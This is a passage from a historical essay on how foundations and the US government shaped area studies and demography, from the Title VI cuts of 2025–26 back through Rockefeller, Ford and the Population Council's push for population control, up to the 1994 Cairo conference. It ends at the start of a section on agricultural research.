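In spring 2025 the Department of Education closed the office that ran Title VI. In September it told all 228 grantees that their funding would stop. Magdó reports that the department told all of them that the programmes were "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", and gave no evidence that any particular grantee had performed badly. *Funding for International Education Terminated*, a bulletin from NAICU, the association of private American colleges, puts the total at $86 million, which the department moved to historically Black colleges. Grantees had a week to request reconsideration, though the money was already gone. At least 80 centres and programmes did so, and the department turned them all down.

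Students were the first to lose funding. About 1,900 had been expecting language fellowships worth more than $30 million in total. Wisconsin Public Radio counted more than fifty fellows in the state receiving $15,000 to $38,000 a year, and eight centres that lost their grants. Many universities used leftover funds but could cover only part of the gap.

Universities paid the tenured professors, who mostly kept their jobs. Staff paid from the grants were at risk. They included coordinators who ran fellowships and worked with schools, as well as language teachers outside the tenure system, some of whom lost their posts. Some centres had no operating budget for 2025–26. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced that it would close all six of its area centres, then reversed the decision after receiving more than 400 pages of letters in their defence.

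The cuts had large effects even though the sums were small. Thirteen centres for Russia, Eastern Europe and Eurasia lost just over $3.3 million in total, or about $250,000 each. At a payout of 4 percent, an endowment of a little over $6 million would permanently replace each centre's loss. By 1966 Ford had given its recipient universities an average of nearly $8 million each, if the usual total is right, in dollars that bought about ten times as much as today's. Ford wanted the field to grow quickly, and it did. If Ford had put more of the money into endowments, there would have been fewer new programmes in 1966, but the field would probably have faced fewer emergencies in 2025.

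Congress restored the funding in January 2026 with votes from both parties, and ordered the department to keep enough staff to administer it. But the administration still decided what the money was for. Instead of the usual competition, the Education and State departments announced a $70 million programme called Centers Aligned with Areas for National Need, according to NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants*. The programme would fund fifty to sixty projects at $1.2 to $1.4 million each, whereas the old centre and fellowship programmes had 124 grantees.

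The U.S. Department of Education gave Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Hungarian, Polish, Russian and Czech as examples of the languages it wanted, and Latin America, Europe and Russia as examples of regions. It also allowed "other languages", and the law already required it to consult federal agencies about national needs. Even so, a list of strategic languages that includes Italian but not Chinese, Arabic or Persian is odd, and any centre planning an application would have noticed.

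On 25 September 2026, the administration moved to cancel $69.6 million of the $70.3 million that Congress had provided for these domestic programmes. A president may withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it, as Hermes (2026) explains in *Trump rescinds funds from higher ed programs*. This request came five days before the money expired, so the administration could withhold it until then. JNCL, which lobbies for language teaching, warned in *White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to rescind $810 million* that applicants might receive no awards.

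The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, told lawmakers that the president could not lawfully hold the money past the deadline. Even the Senate's Republican leader expected litigation (Freking 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). The administration had used the same method on foreign aid a year earlier. A district court ruled against it, but the Supreme Court suspended that ruling and the aid money lapsed. The Supreme Court had given weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, which may not help him with grants to American universities. But a centre that wins in court years later will still have lost its staff. When the fiscal year ended on 30 September, the field faced a second year without its main outside income.

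Area studies survived the loss of its largest foundation, but the centres did so by finding another outside funder. The Rockefeller Archive Center says that most of the programmes the foundation helped to start still exist. That achievement is mostly the universities', since they took on the professors. The centres and the teaching of languages with few students never became financially independent.

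### Did the field lose its point as well?

Other critics think area studies gave up too much along with its patrons. In their view, the early centres had the clear job of explaining particular countries to people who had to deal with them. Without that job, the field drifted into topics that interested only other academics, and its disciplines had nothing in common except the region they studied.

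Area studies' trouble started while its funders were still generous. SSRC's *Early Cold War Research and the Enduring Relevance Question*, an essay drawn from the book *The Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), traces it to the early Cold War, when Talcott Parsons and Gabriel Almond, two leading social scientists close to the council, tried to make their disciplines both more scientific and more useful to government. They ended up making them less useful, because the new science rewarded general theory over knowledge of particular places. Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller spent heavily on regional experts and, in the same years, on the behavioural movement behind this science, which led political science departments to value those experts less.

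Middle East Forum's *How Academia Failed the Nation* makes a similar case about the decline of regional studies, and insists that nobody can model a disagreement between Europe and America without talking to Europeans. It also admits that area specialists tend to become parochial. Foreign Exchanges' *The Decline and Fall of Area Studies* sees this as less of a problem, because it holds that the purpose is to study places for their own sake, not as cases for a universal theory. It is more concerned about academic freedom, because both Washington and university administrators have been putting pressure on area departments, especially Columbia's Middle Eastern, South Asian and African department. If that continues, the freedom Fairbank's students had to reach their own conclusions may turn out to have been less secure than it looked.

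Area studies may also have had little policy relevance to lose. Lockman found little sign that Middle East scholars influenced policy even when the foundations were courting them, and the specialists who opposed the Vietnam War offered the government relevant advice that it didn't want. The complaint that the field lost coherence is stronger, since the regional committees had helped hold it together and nothing fully replaced them.

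The national-interest argument for area studies has outlasted its appeal to the foundations. *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026) reports that when the administration moved against Title VI in 2026, advocates of international education warned of damage to national security and to the supply of language specialists. Schuyler Wallace had asked Rockefeller for money on much the same grounds in 1945.

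## How demography was built to support population control

The foundations that funded area studies wanted experts and mostly left the findings to them, but demography's patrons more often had a particular conclusion in mind. Several favoured population control, meaning policies to lower birth rates, especially in poorer countries. They hoped research would show why it was needed and how to make it work.

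### Scripps and Milbank

Edward Scripps, a newspaper owner, thought overpopulation explained the poverty he had seen in Asia, and he feared the same for the United States. He found Warren Thompson's doctoral thesis in Columbia University's library. It was about Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply. Scripps took Thompson to the Far East on his yacht, and in 1922 he founded the first population research centre in the United States, at Miami University in Ohio, for Thompson to run.

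Frank Notestein was an economist who worked for, or took grants from, nearly every patron of demography after Scripps. In *Reminiscences*, his 1971 account of the field's early years, he recalls that two deaths in quick succession depleted the Scripps estate and left the centre with about $15,000 a year. Even on that income, Thompson and his colleague P. K. Whelpton became the federal government's regular source of population forecasts in the 1930s.

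The Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York public health charity, entered the field in 1928, largely because of one trustee, the banker Thomas Cochran. Its staff told Notestein, whom the Fund hired that October, that Cochran had refused to keep voting for public health grants unless the Fund also took up population and birth control. In 1931 the Fund gave $600 for the meeting that founded the Population Association of America, the field's professional body. In 1936 it paid for the Office of Population Research at Princeton, the first graduate programme in demography in the United States, with Notestein in charge.

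Kiser estimates in *The Work of the Milbank Memorial Fund in Population Since 1928* that the Fund spent a little over $2.75 million on population up to 1970, including $366,458 in general support for the Princeton office. The university supplied the rooms and, after five years, the director's salary, while grants covered almost everything else.

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing who has children, was part of the Fund's purpose. According to Merchant (2021), in *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, the Fund hoped to spread birth control among the poor while encouraging larger families in the white middle class. Frederick Osborn, a retired businessman who was secretary of the American Eugenics Society for much of the century, linked the Fund to Princeton. Princetoniana Museum's *Office of Population Research* credits him with persuading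 the university to accept the new office and Milbank to finance it. The Fund gave the society itself only $48,000, all from 1959 onwards, so its eugenic interests show mainly in what it paid demographers to study.

Some of that research contradicted what eugenicists believed. Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins, had tended to attribute the larger families of the poor to biology. He changed his mind when his own Milbank-funded study traced the difference overwhelmingly to contraception. This is some evidence that early demographers could let data change their views, though the finding also suited the fund, which wanted to promote birth control.

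Notestein knew of only one case of explicit censorship in the field, and no funder was responsible for it. In 1938 a federal committee published a chapter by Clyde Kiser, a Milbank staff member, without the pages that summarised the evidence on contraception. The committee's chairman, a Harvard professor, had cut them without telling anyone, to avoid trouble.

### Rockefeller's first grant

In the early 1940s, the Princeton demographers did not see population growth as the main obstacle facing poor countries. Their theory of demographic transition held that as a country modernises, death rates fall before birth rates, so its population grows quickly for a while and then settles. In 1944 Notestein and his colleague Kingsley Davis argued that colonial rule had stalled this process by improving public health enough to lower death rates while holding back the industry that would have lowered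 birth rates. They recommended decolonisation and development aid.

The Rockefeller Foundation made its first grant to the office that same year and immediately became its largest funder. Milbank was giving $10,000 a year by then, so a fairly modest grant would have been enough to make Rockefeller the largest. Social scientists linked to the foundation doubted that decolonisation and aid would work as Notestein and Davis expected. Within a few years Notestein was arguing that population growth itself kept farming countries poor, and his explanation no longer included imperialism.

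Merchant, a historian of the field, thinks Notestein was "likely" responding to those doubts. She cites two letters from the summer of 1944, both to Joseph Willits at Rockefeller, but no request that Notestein change his view. He may have found the criticism convincing. She also suggests that he realised American philanthropists had no intention of paying for economic development abroad, and so looked for something they would support.

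Rockefeller as an institution was not pressing for birth control. In 1948 it sent Notestein, his colleague Irene Taeuber and two of its own staff on a three-month tour of the Far East. By Notestein's account, the group's physician came home so excited about birth control that he virtually lost interest in malaria. The board then turned down even a mild proposal for a demographic project in Ceylon, reportedly because John Foster Dulles opposed it. Some of the medical staff feared making enemies of Catholic governments, and others preferred to increase the food supply. Notestein thought the foundation "sublimated its interests in birth control" by paying for demography at universities, so Princeton got its money partly because research was the safer alternative.

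### The Population Council

John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a trustee and the founder's grandson, had pressed for the 1948 tour and was unhappy with the result. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he and the National Academy of Sciences sponsored a conference on population problems at Williamsburg, Virginia, in June 1952. By November he had incorporated the Population Council, an independent body that paid for demographic research, new contraceptives and help for family planning programmes abroad.

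Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council* reports that Rockefeller's own first gifts to the Council were $100,000 and then $1.25 million. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund gave almost half a million dollars in 1955. The Ford Foundation gave $600,000 and later in the decade another $1.4 million, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. These are presumably the two grants that Harkavy dates to 1954 and 1957 in *The Population Movement Flourishes*. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford supplied more than 40 percent of the Council's budget between 1954 and 1968.

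The Council had two main patrons, though its list of donors was longer. Rockefeller, his family's fund and later the Rockefeller Foundation all drew on the same fortune.

Ford was cautious at first. It limited its first grant to demography, then allowed biomedical research but not birth control, and finally dropped nearly all restrictions. The first two grants came from its behavioural sciences programme. Harkavy, himself a Ford officer, thought the programme's officers didn't find population memorable. Bernard Berelson, who ran the programme and later became the Council's president, left population out of his final report in 1957.

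The eugenic connection continued through Osborn, who was the Council's first executive officer and then its president from 1957 to 1959. In those years the Council made regular grants to the American Eugenics Society.

### A pamphlet and a model

In 1954 Hugh Moore, who had made a fortune from the Dixie Cup, sent American business leaders and diplomats a pamphlet called "The Population Bomb". It warned that excess births kept countries poor, and that their poverty would lead to communist revolution and eventually nuclear war. Moore had taken most of this from Guy Irving Burch, a eugenicist who had been predicting a "population explosion" since the 1930s, when demographers were worried about population decline.

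The pamphlet persuaded Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, that loans to countries with fast-growing populations would be wasted. But it argued so openly from American interests that he could hardly send it to the governments he meant to turn down. He asked Notestein for a different pamphlet explaining to poor countries that population growth was blocking their own development. Notestein replied that he could not write it because he had no evidence that this was true. Most developed countries had also grown considerably in population as they developed. Black then arranged for the Bank to pay Notestein's office for a study.

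Merchant takes Notestein's reply from interviews given in 1979 and 1988 by Ansley Coale, one of the study's two authors. Notestein's memoir mentions the Bank's money but not the pamphlet. Still, Coale was in a good position to know, and the story does not flatter his own work, so it is probably broadly right. Notestein refused to state a conclusion he couldn't support, then accepted money to study the question Black had chosen.

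Coale had done graduate work at Princeton on a Milbank fellowship. His co-author, Edgar Hoover, was a CIA economist. They studied India, which had good census data and a cooperative government. To simulate how births affected incomes, Coale projected India's population thirty years ahead under several birth rates, and Hoover projected the economy for each. They assumed that households with fewer children would save more, that the savings would pay for investment and that investment would raise output. *Population Growth and Economic Development in Low Income Countries* (1958) concluded that income per head would be 40 percent higher after thirty years if birth rates fell by half.

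A much simpler calculation shows how assumptions like these produce the answer. The figures are only an illustration, not Coale and Hoover's own. Let s be the share of income that a country saves and invests, v the capital it needs for each extra unit of yearly output, and n the growth rate of its population. Then, roughly:

growth of income per head = s/v − n

If the country saves 10 percent and v is 3, output grows by 10/3, or about 3.3, percent a year. Income per head then grows by about 0.8 percent a year if population grows at 2.5 percent, and by about 1.8 percent if population grows at 1.5 percent. After thirty years, the slower-growing population is about 34 percent richer per head. If smaller families also raise saving from 10 to 11 percent, the advantage increases to about 48 percent.

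This calculation used no facts about births and incomes. Its formula makes output depend on capital alone, so an extra person takes a share of income and adds nothing to it. But more people also do more work. If each percentage point of population growth added half a point to output growth, cutting population growth by one point would raise growth in output per head by only half a point. The advantage after thirty years would then drop to about 16 percent. If each point of population growth added a full point to output growth, there would be no advantage.

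Coale and Hoover only had to assume that each additional person would add less to national income than the average person's share, which is a less extreme assumption than the formula. It is easier to defend over thirty years than over sixty, because children cost money for a decade or more before they earn any. But in the 1950s nobody knew how population size affected income per head, and the study did not investigate it. Later research found that the effect depended on a country's institutions and its place in the world economy.

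The study's promoters also claimed more than it supported. It found that lower birth rates could speed up economic growth, not that high ones would prevent it. By 1967 Coale was calling continued high fertility "an impediment if not a total barrier" to development, and the Council presented the study in much the same way. Merchant's *How Foundations Got the U.S. Government Invested in International Population Control* (2016) reports that the Council circulated the study to scientists and heads of state in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The National Academies' memoir *Ansley J. Coale* credits the book with setting the research agenda on population and growth, so many other economists and demographers came to work on the question Black had paid for.

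Coale and Hoover's study took five years to have an effect in Washington. A committee on military aid cited it in 1959 when recommending that the United States help other countries lower their birth rates, but Catholic bishops objected and President Eisenhower declared that birth control was no business of government. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, was annoyed that religious objections had prevailed over scientific advice. After leaving office, Kistiakowsky organised a National Academy of Sciences report, paid for by the Council. Merchant finds that he had decided in advance that the report would endorse government action, and that the panel did little more than reproduce Coale and Hoover's results. To newspaper readers in 1963, the report would have looked like independent support for the study.

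That year, President Kennedy offered family planning assistance to any country that asked. The government's budget for population control abroad rose from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972. Merchant attributes much of the increase to Moore's lobbying and newspaper advertisements.

### Ford's centres and the attitude surveys

Ford began funding university population centres in the 1960s, starting with Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina. It chose places that already had strong demographers, and Notestein insists that several of these groups had purely academic origins. As in area studies, Ford put the centres between departments, where they could draw on both sociologists and economists.

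Ford was open about its purpose. In 1968 three of its officers wrote in *Demography*, the field's journal, that a foundation concerned with human welfare had to give "high priority to helping nations reduce their fertility". A year earlier McGeorge Bundy, Ford's president, had announced a $15.7 million programme to develop better methods of birth control. The Harvard Crimson's *Ford Grant Awarded to Population Center* (1967) reported that Harvard's share would pay for work on the economics and sociology of population, including religious attitudes to family planning. Notestein estimated that until about 1970 Ford spent more on the field than all other organisations and governments combined.

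Up to half the students in a centre might come from abroad. They learned to estimate births and deaths from poor records, a skill their governments badly needed. They also learned to see population growth as a problem that family planning could solve. Mercedes Concepcion, a statistician from the Philippines, took her doctorate at Chicago on a Population Council fellowship. In 1964 Ford set up a population institute in Manila and made her director. Four years later President Ferdinand Marcos put her in charge of a government committee on population, which recommended a national family planning programme, and in 1971 he signed it into law. American and United Nations agencies provided most of the money. Ford and Council officers believed, correctly in this case, that governments would listen to local scientists more readily than to Americans.

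The Council and Ford also paid for surveys. In the early 1960s the Council had a cheap new contraceptive to promote, a plastic intrauterine device called the Lippes Loop. It began a series of surveys on women's "knowledge, attitudes and practices of contraception", and by 1970 researchers had completed about 400 in at least fifty countries. The Council used the surveys mainly to show governments that their citizens wanted family planning. They were also partly a way of promoting contraception, because the interviewers told women about it. Princeton demographers used birth histories from the interviews to work out birth and death rates for countries without reliable records.

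The wording of the questions made such a result likely. A survey in Taiwan told women that some couples do something to avoid "getting pregnant too often or having too many children", then asked whether they approved of this. "Too often" and "too many" already imply excess, so few women were likely to object. A woman could also approve of other couples' precautions without wanting an intrauterine device herself, but the Council counted her approval as evidence of demand.

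Critics also complained that foreign experts who did not speak the language had written the interview questions, and that poorly trained interviewers read them quickly to women who could not read. Interviewers sometimes explained what a question meant and steered women towards a suitable answer. Some women said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, while others lied, refused to answer or made fun of the interview. Analysts then sorted the replies into standard categories, so the mockery and refusals disappeared from the results. Merchant's source for some of this is a 1967 review in *Demography* by Philip Hauser, who directed Chicago's Ford-funded centre, so at least one senior beneficiary felt free to criticise evidence that his patrons relied on.

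Merchant suspects that the Council's leaders wanted inflated figures, because they had expected to find little demand. Her evidence establishes only that expectation, and hurried interviews with leading questions would have exaggerated demand even if nobody had planned it. She concedes that real demand was probably higher than the Council had expected, though almost certainly lower than the surveys suggested. In 1966 the Council used the results to back a statement, drafted by Berelson and signed by twelve heads of state, that called access to family planning a human right.

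### Whose idea was overpopulation?

Merchant argues that the idea of overpopulation came from outside demography. She says businessmen, philanthropists and diplomats feared that growing populations abroad would threaten American power and trade, so they built up demography to give their programme scientific authority. The research, she says, came afterwards and never fully supported them. She contrasts this with histories by Matthew Connelly, Alison Bashford and others, which she thinks assume that population control was a response to demographers' evidence of dangerous growth.

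On the World Bank study, the order of events clearly supports her, since the pamphlet came first and Notestein told Black that the evidence did not exist. Notestein agreed that wealthy individuals had started most of the field's institutions, and wrote that universities mostly "had to be pushed or bribed" to take part. But he thought that major events, above all rapid population growth in poor countries after the war, had done more than any patron to change opinion. The patrons had funded most of his career, and he had run the Council from 1959, so he had reason to play down their influence.

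Her argument is weaker for Asia, as her own evidence shows. Gyan Chand and Radhakamal Mukerjee, Indian economists who advised the government, were already blaming India's poverty on overpopulation rather than colonial misrule. India put family planning into its first five-year plan and asked the Council for help years before Coale and Hoover published anything. Japan's birth rate fell sharply once abortion became legal after the war. Elites in several countries also had their own reasons for wanting fewer births among the poor. In Jamaica, middle-class nationalists had taken up birth control under colonial rule, partly to show that they were fit to govern.

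So American patrons did not have to supply the idea everywhere. Even Thompson had written his thesis on Malthus before Scripps found him. But the patrons could choose which ideas to fund and which demographers would train the next generation. By the time of the United Nations population conference in Bucharest in 1974, 125 countries had government family planning programmes, but French-speaking countries had mostly stayed out of the Council's programmes. Their demographers usually trained in France, where the profession favoured higher birth rates and had little regard for American ideas about population growth. The contrast suggests that who paid for a demographer's training mattered, although these countries also had closer ties to France in most other respects.

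## How demography came to contradict its founders

The case for population control rested largely on Coale and Hoover's claim that lower birth rates would make poor countries richer. Economists and demographers in Latin America began to dispute that claim in the late 1960s. According to Merchant's *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World*, they argued that fewer births could not substitute for structural change in their economies. Unlike most French-speaking countries, Latin America was within the patrons' reach. The Population Council had funded and staffed a United Nations training institute for demographers in Santiago since 1957.

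### Bucharest

American foundation officers went to the UN's World Population Conference in Bucharest in August 1974 expecting governments to commit to slower population growth. Sweden and the United States had led the drafting of a plan of action. Delegates added more than 300 amendments, and a majority rejected an American proposal for smaller families. Many delegates came from newly independent countries and suspected donors of wanting to meddle in their affairs. Karan Singh of India said that "development is the best contraceptive". The final plan treated family planning as one part of development and covered help for couples who could not have children as well as those who wanted fewer.

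Much of this resistance was to foreign direction rather than to birth control. Merchant notes that Peru dropped its support for population control after the conference, but India and China stepped up coercive policies at home.

The bigger shock for the professionals came from John D. Rockefeller 3rd, the founder of the Population Council. In 1973 he hired Joan Dunlop, a women's health advocate, for a fresh view of the subject. That year about two dozen population experts, none of them women and only two from poorer countries, met at the Rockefeller Foundation's villa on Lake Como. Dunlop told Rockefeller that a few men controlled the field's money and ideas and had "a stranglehold on it".

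Bernard Berelson, the Council's president, drafted an early version of Rockefeller's speech for Bucharest. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Dunlop and Adrienne Germain, another women's health advocate, wrote the one he gave. It called for a "deep and probing reappraisal" of population work and for urgent attention to women's role in development. In the Population Reference Bureau's *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council* (2000), Dunlop recalls that many people who had worked on contraception and family planning took the speech as a professional and personal rejection. She was not neutral, but Sheldon Segal, who ran the Council's medical research and was on the other side, also felt that Rockefeller had sold them out.

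Berelson resigned soon afterwards, officially because of ill health. In 1976 Rockefeller and Dunlop replaced him with George Zeidenstein, a Ford field officer and self-described feminist, against the advice of Berelson and of Oscar Harkavy at Ford.

Rockefeller got a new adviser, then changed his mind and the Council's direction. The experts he had supported for two decades defended the founding aim but couldn't stop him, so this was not a case of demography becoming independent of its founder.

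### The 1986 study

The challenge from within the research came twelve years later, after the politics had changed. Birth rates in poorer countries were falling, and foundation support for the field had dropped sharply after Bucharest. In 1981 the economist Julian Simon published *The Ultimate Resource*, which argued that a growing population stimulates technology and markets. The Reagan administration took a similar view at the next UN population conference, in Mexico City in 1984.

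The US Agency for International Development, which paid for family planning abroad, asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the evidence. The Rockefeller and Hewlett foundations helped fund the work. A working group of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, wrote the resulting report, *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986).

The group asked what would happen if a government policy lowered fertility while death rates stayed the same. It divided this into nine questions, including whether slower population growth would leave more natural resources per person, give each worker more capital, improve schooling and health, or reduce inequality. For most of these, it compared the theory with histories of single countries and with differences between countries. It also commissioned 17 papers. The National Research Council noted that countries with faster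 population growth did not generally have slower growth in income per head. But it put little weight on this, because a simple correlation can't show what a policy would cause.

The group found several of the standard arguments for population control weak. Slower growth would delay the exhaustion of a mineral, for example, but would not necessarily let more people use it in the end, and rising prices would encourage substitutes in any case. The argument was stronger for forests, air and water that people hold in common. Parents with fewer children would also probably spend more on each child's health and education. But the group found little evidence that a country's savings rate depended on its population growth or age structure, a link that Coale and Hoover had needed to get their result.

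The main remaining effect was that population growth spread capital over more workers. For illustration, the group assumed that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.5 percent. Cutting the annual population growth rate by one percentage point would then leave income per head 16 percent higher after thirty years. The National Research Council considered this gain substantial but "comparatively modest", and nowhere near enough to make a poor country rich.

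The 1986 estimate is best compared with the Academy's own 1971 report, since Coale and Hoover's 40 percent assumed a much larger fall in births. The 1986 example had the birth rate falling from 37 to 27 per 1,000 people. According to the 1971 report, a fall from 40 to 30 could shorten the time a poor region needed to double its income per head from just over 25 years to 18. That implies roughly one extra percentage point of growth a year, or about a third more income per head after thirty years. By 1986, the Academy's estimate of the benefit from almost the same fall in births had roughly halved.

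Neither figure deserves much confidence. The 1986 group warned that its calculation left out the better health and schooling of a smaller generation, which would add to the gain, and the tendency of farming methods to improve as land gets crowded, which would reduce it. The group was more confident that markets and government policy mattered more than birth rates. In China, rural income per person rose 15 percent a year between 1979 and 1984, and the group attributed this mostly to farm reforms rather than to the state's severe limits on family size.

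The group still supported family planning programmes. Surveys showed that many women in poorer countries had children they had not wanted, and helping them avoid this was worthwhile whatever its effect on the economy. Drastic legal or financial penalties for having children were much harder to justify. AID could accept the study's conclusions fairly easily, because they weakened the founders' main argument without undermining their main programme.

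Sources disagree about how much the study changed. Kelley's *The Population Debate in Historical Perspective* calls its impact profound, while the essay *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?* complains that everyone ignored it except reviewers in a few scholarly journals. They may have had different audiences in mind, since the essay was concerned with the popular press around the 1992 environment conference in Rio de Janeiro. Specialists certainly noticed the study, which went through five printings by 1991. Within months of the first printing, Kelley explained its conclusions to a convention of plant pathologists in a lecture called *The Population Explosion* (1986).

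Kelley doubts that many economic demographers had changed their minds. He thinks economists had gained influence at the expense of demographers and biologists. Four of the working group's nine members came from economics departments and two from the World Bank, which gives his view some support. But Samuel Preston, who had the main responsibility for the first draft, worked at Pennsylvania's population centre, and Eva Mueller worked at Michigan's. Ford had helped to build both centres, so at least some of the people who contradicted the founders worked at institutions the founders had paid for.

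### Who could afford to disagree

Graduate students at Wisconsin, Michigan and Cornell had tried to start this argument much earlier. In 1969 they formed Concerned Demographers and founded a journal, *Concerned Demography*. They wrote that population centres discouraged criticism of family planning for fear of losing government and foundation contracts. In 1971 they published an article by Eric Weiss-Altaner on fertility decline, savings and growth, which Merchant cites as an example of the attack on Coale and Hoover.

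Greenhalgh (1996), in *The Social Construction of Population Science*, describes how their elders responded. Michigan's centre refused to let students use its facilities to prepare an issue of the journal. Otis Dudley Duncan, the president of the Population Association of America, suggested that dissidents could always leave. The journal closed in 1974 after thirteen issues, with a debt of several hundred dollars that any established centre could easily have paid.

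The students went on to faculty jobs. Greenhalgh sees the job offers as a way of absorbing them into the establishment. The offers are also evidence that a young demographer could attack the field's patrons in print and still have a career, although perhaps only by giving up the attack. Mainstream journals published little such criticism. Greenhalgh searched the two leading ones from 1969 to 1975 and found three articles that loosely reflected the radical criticism of the time, only one of which was openly critical.

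The members of the 1986 group had much more secure positions. Most of the academics among them had university posts, and a Yale economist who lost a population grant was unlikely to lose his job. Demographers were less secure because few universities had a demography department. They usually belonged to both a sociology department, which gave them the standing of a professor, and a population centre with its own grants.

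Good data also helped demographers contradict the field's founders. Researchers at the Princeton office that Frank Notestein had built studied how birth rates had fallen across Europe. They found that the social and economic causes in transition theory, a version of which Notestein had worked out at Princeton, explained less of the decline than they had expected.

People outside the working group reviewed the 1986 study before it appeared, as the Academy's rules required, but peer review can't be the whole explanation. The Academy had also put its name to the 1963 report, which the Council alone had paid for and whose organiser had decided the outcome beforehand. The 1986 study had several funders, and the largest, the US government, was divided. AID ran the family planning programmes while the White House doubted that population growth was much of a problem, so any conclusion would have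 had some support in Washington.

Federal money had become important to demography in the late 1960s, and much of it came from AID. The National Institute of Child Health and Human Development may have given sceptics another place to apply for funding, since a research agency has less reason than an aid agency to want a particular answer. Greenhalgh lists the institute's role among the important subjects missing from her history. Federal research money was not necessarily neutral either. The students alleged that advisory panels at the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation excluded left-wing scholars.

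### Did the funders narrow the field?

Paul Demeny of the Population Council made the sharpest criticism of the funders. In 1975 he founded *Population and Development Review* there, partly to publish the broad social research that family planning money had pushed aside. In a 1988 article that Greenhalgh quotes, he argued that AID had created an "industrial mode of research" and reduced social science to the "handmaiden" of family planning programmes. In his account, the agency wanted standardised studies that could be repeated in one country after another.

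He complained mostly about the questions researchers asked. Those paid to improve a programme studied how to supply contraceptives and run the service. They had much less reason to ask why a farming family might want six children, although the answer could determine whether the programme worked.

Preston came close to conceding the point in 1993, when he wrote that outside demand influenced research in demography more than in other social sciences, partly because the field was small and had no secure place in universities. John Kantner had been blunter as president of the Population Association in 1982, saying that in the war against population growth "truth often fell before expediency". Both men had done well in the field, which makes their admissions more persuasive than the students' version.

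AID can't have started the narrowing, however. Hodgson (1983), in *Demography as social science and policy science*, traces a turn from social science to policy in Notestein's and Kingsley Davis's writings from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, before AID existed. In Greenhalgh's summary, demographers began asking more practical questions and became less interested in history. They also paid less attention to social structure and more to individual choices, treating people as rational and lacking only contraceptives.

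Historians disagree about the cause. Merchant stresses the doubts of social scientists linked to the Rockefeller Foundation. Simon Szreter points to the Communist victory in China in 1949. Notestein had been in China on Rockefeller's tour as the civil war turned in the Communists' favour, and that same year he was calling for birth control programmes to begin without waiting for economic development. Both explanations could be true, since the foundation's money and the Cold War pushed him in the same direction.

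Greenhalgh, an anthropologist who spent ten years at the Population Council, thinks these histories are too hard on demographers. She objects that Demeny makes them look unprincipled and Hodgson makes them look blind to their own prejudices. She argues that every social science has had to balance scholarship against its funders' wishes, and that demography was in an unusually weak position because it emerged after American universities had settled which social sciences would have departments. She also points out that a significant part of the field either never worked on family planning or doubted that the programmes did much to lower birth rates.

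But her own account is bleaker than theirs in one respect. When the pressure from funders eased in the 1980s, demographers had a chance to rethink why birth rates fall, but in her view they mostly went back to older ideas. The increasingly popular theory treated smaller families as a Western innovation that spreads to other countries, much as the family planning programmes had assumed. She concludes that decades of policy work may have left the field "institutionally incapable" of producing broader theories.

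That seems too strong for a field that had two major journals with quite different editorial preferences. But her explanation of how a funder's influence can outlast its grants is convincing. Ten institutions produced about a third of the articles in *Demography* between 1964 and 1992. Their professors trained the next generation mainly in technique and then refereed its papers, so a funder that had chosen the original centres didn't need to interfere further.

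Demeny was largely right that the money narrowed the agenda. But the 1986 study shows that a narrow agenda did not guarantee the conclusion, at least when the question of population and income was studied by people who could safely give an unwelcome answer.

### Cairo and a new aim

The foundations themselves then dropped the founding aim. In 1989 Ford hired José Barzelatto from the World Health Organization to run its population work. In 1991 he and Margaret Hempel, his assistant programme officer, wrote a new strategy focused on reproductive health, with special attention to disadvantaged women. The new grants also covered HIV, sexual violence and adolescent health.

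The UN's next population conference, in Cairo in September 1994, gave Ford a chance to spread this approach. Ford's officers met in Rio the year before to plan how to influence the outcome. They knew that governments and donors would draw on the official document, and that most of it would be drafted before the conference. The Rockefeller Archive Center, citing figures from the sociologist Perrin Elkind, reports that Ford made $5.5 million in grants connected with the conference, Rockefeller $1.8 million and MacArthur $1.5 million. Some of Ford's grants helped women's groups take part in the regional meetings.

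Adrienne Germain links the two conferences. After helping to write Rockefeller's speech, she ran Ford's population programme in Bangladesh, which supported organisations led by local women. *Setting a New Agenda* (Germain, Nowrojee and Pyne, 1994) presented sexual and reproductive health and rights as that agenda while governments were preparing for Cairo. The 179 governments at the conference approved a programme that emphasised women's equality, health care and right to control their own fertility. Ford's staff told the foundation's trustees that the global shift mirrored the one Ford had made in 1990.

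Feminists had been making these demands since at least Bucharest, so the foundations did not invent the agenda. But Ford promoted it much as it had promoted population control, by paying for research, meetings and networks that would carry its view to governments. Demographers' 1986 findings had made the old economic argument harder to defend, but feminists and foundation officers decided what would replace it, with little input from demographers.

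With this change, demography lost a patron's interest even as its findings became easier to reconcile with that patron's aims. Greenhalgh's history ends in 1992, but she notes that national politics restored the field's funding in the mid-1990s and then threatened it again.

By the 2020s public worry had shifted from overpopulation to falling birth rates, and people were asking experts what to do. The Rockefeller Archive Center sees a parallel with the years before Bucharest and asks what policies a belief in underpopulation might justify. A donor who wanted more births would have a precedent in the Milbank Memorial Fund, which wanted them in the 1930s, at least among the white middle class.

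## Agricultural research: from Rockefeller's Mexican programme to CGIAR

Rockefeller and Ford also built up research on food crops for poor countries, and in this field they recruited the funders who would succeed them. Their work led to CGIAR, a network of research centres that began in 1971 as the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. CGIAR reported revenue of $870 million for 2023, most of it from governments and newer foundations.

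### Four centres

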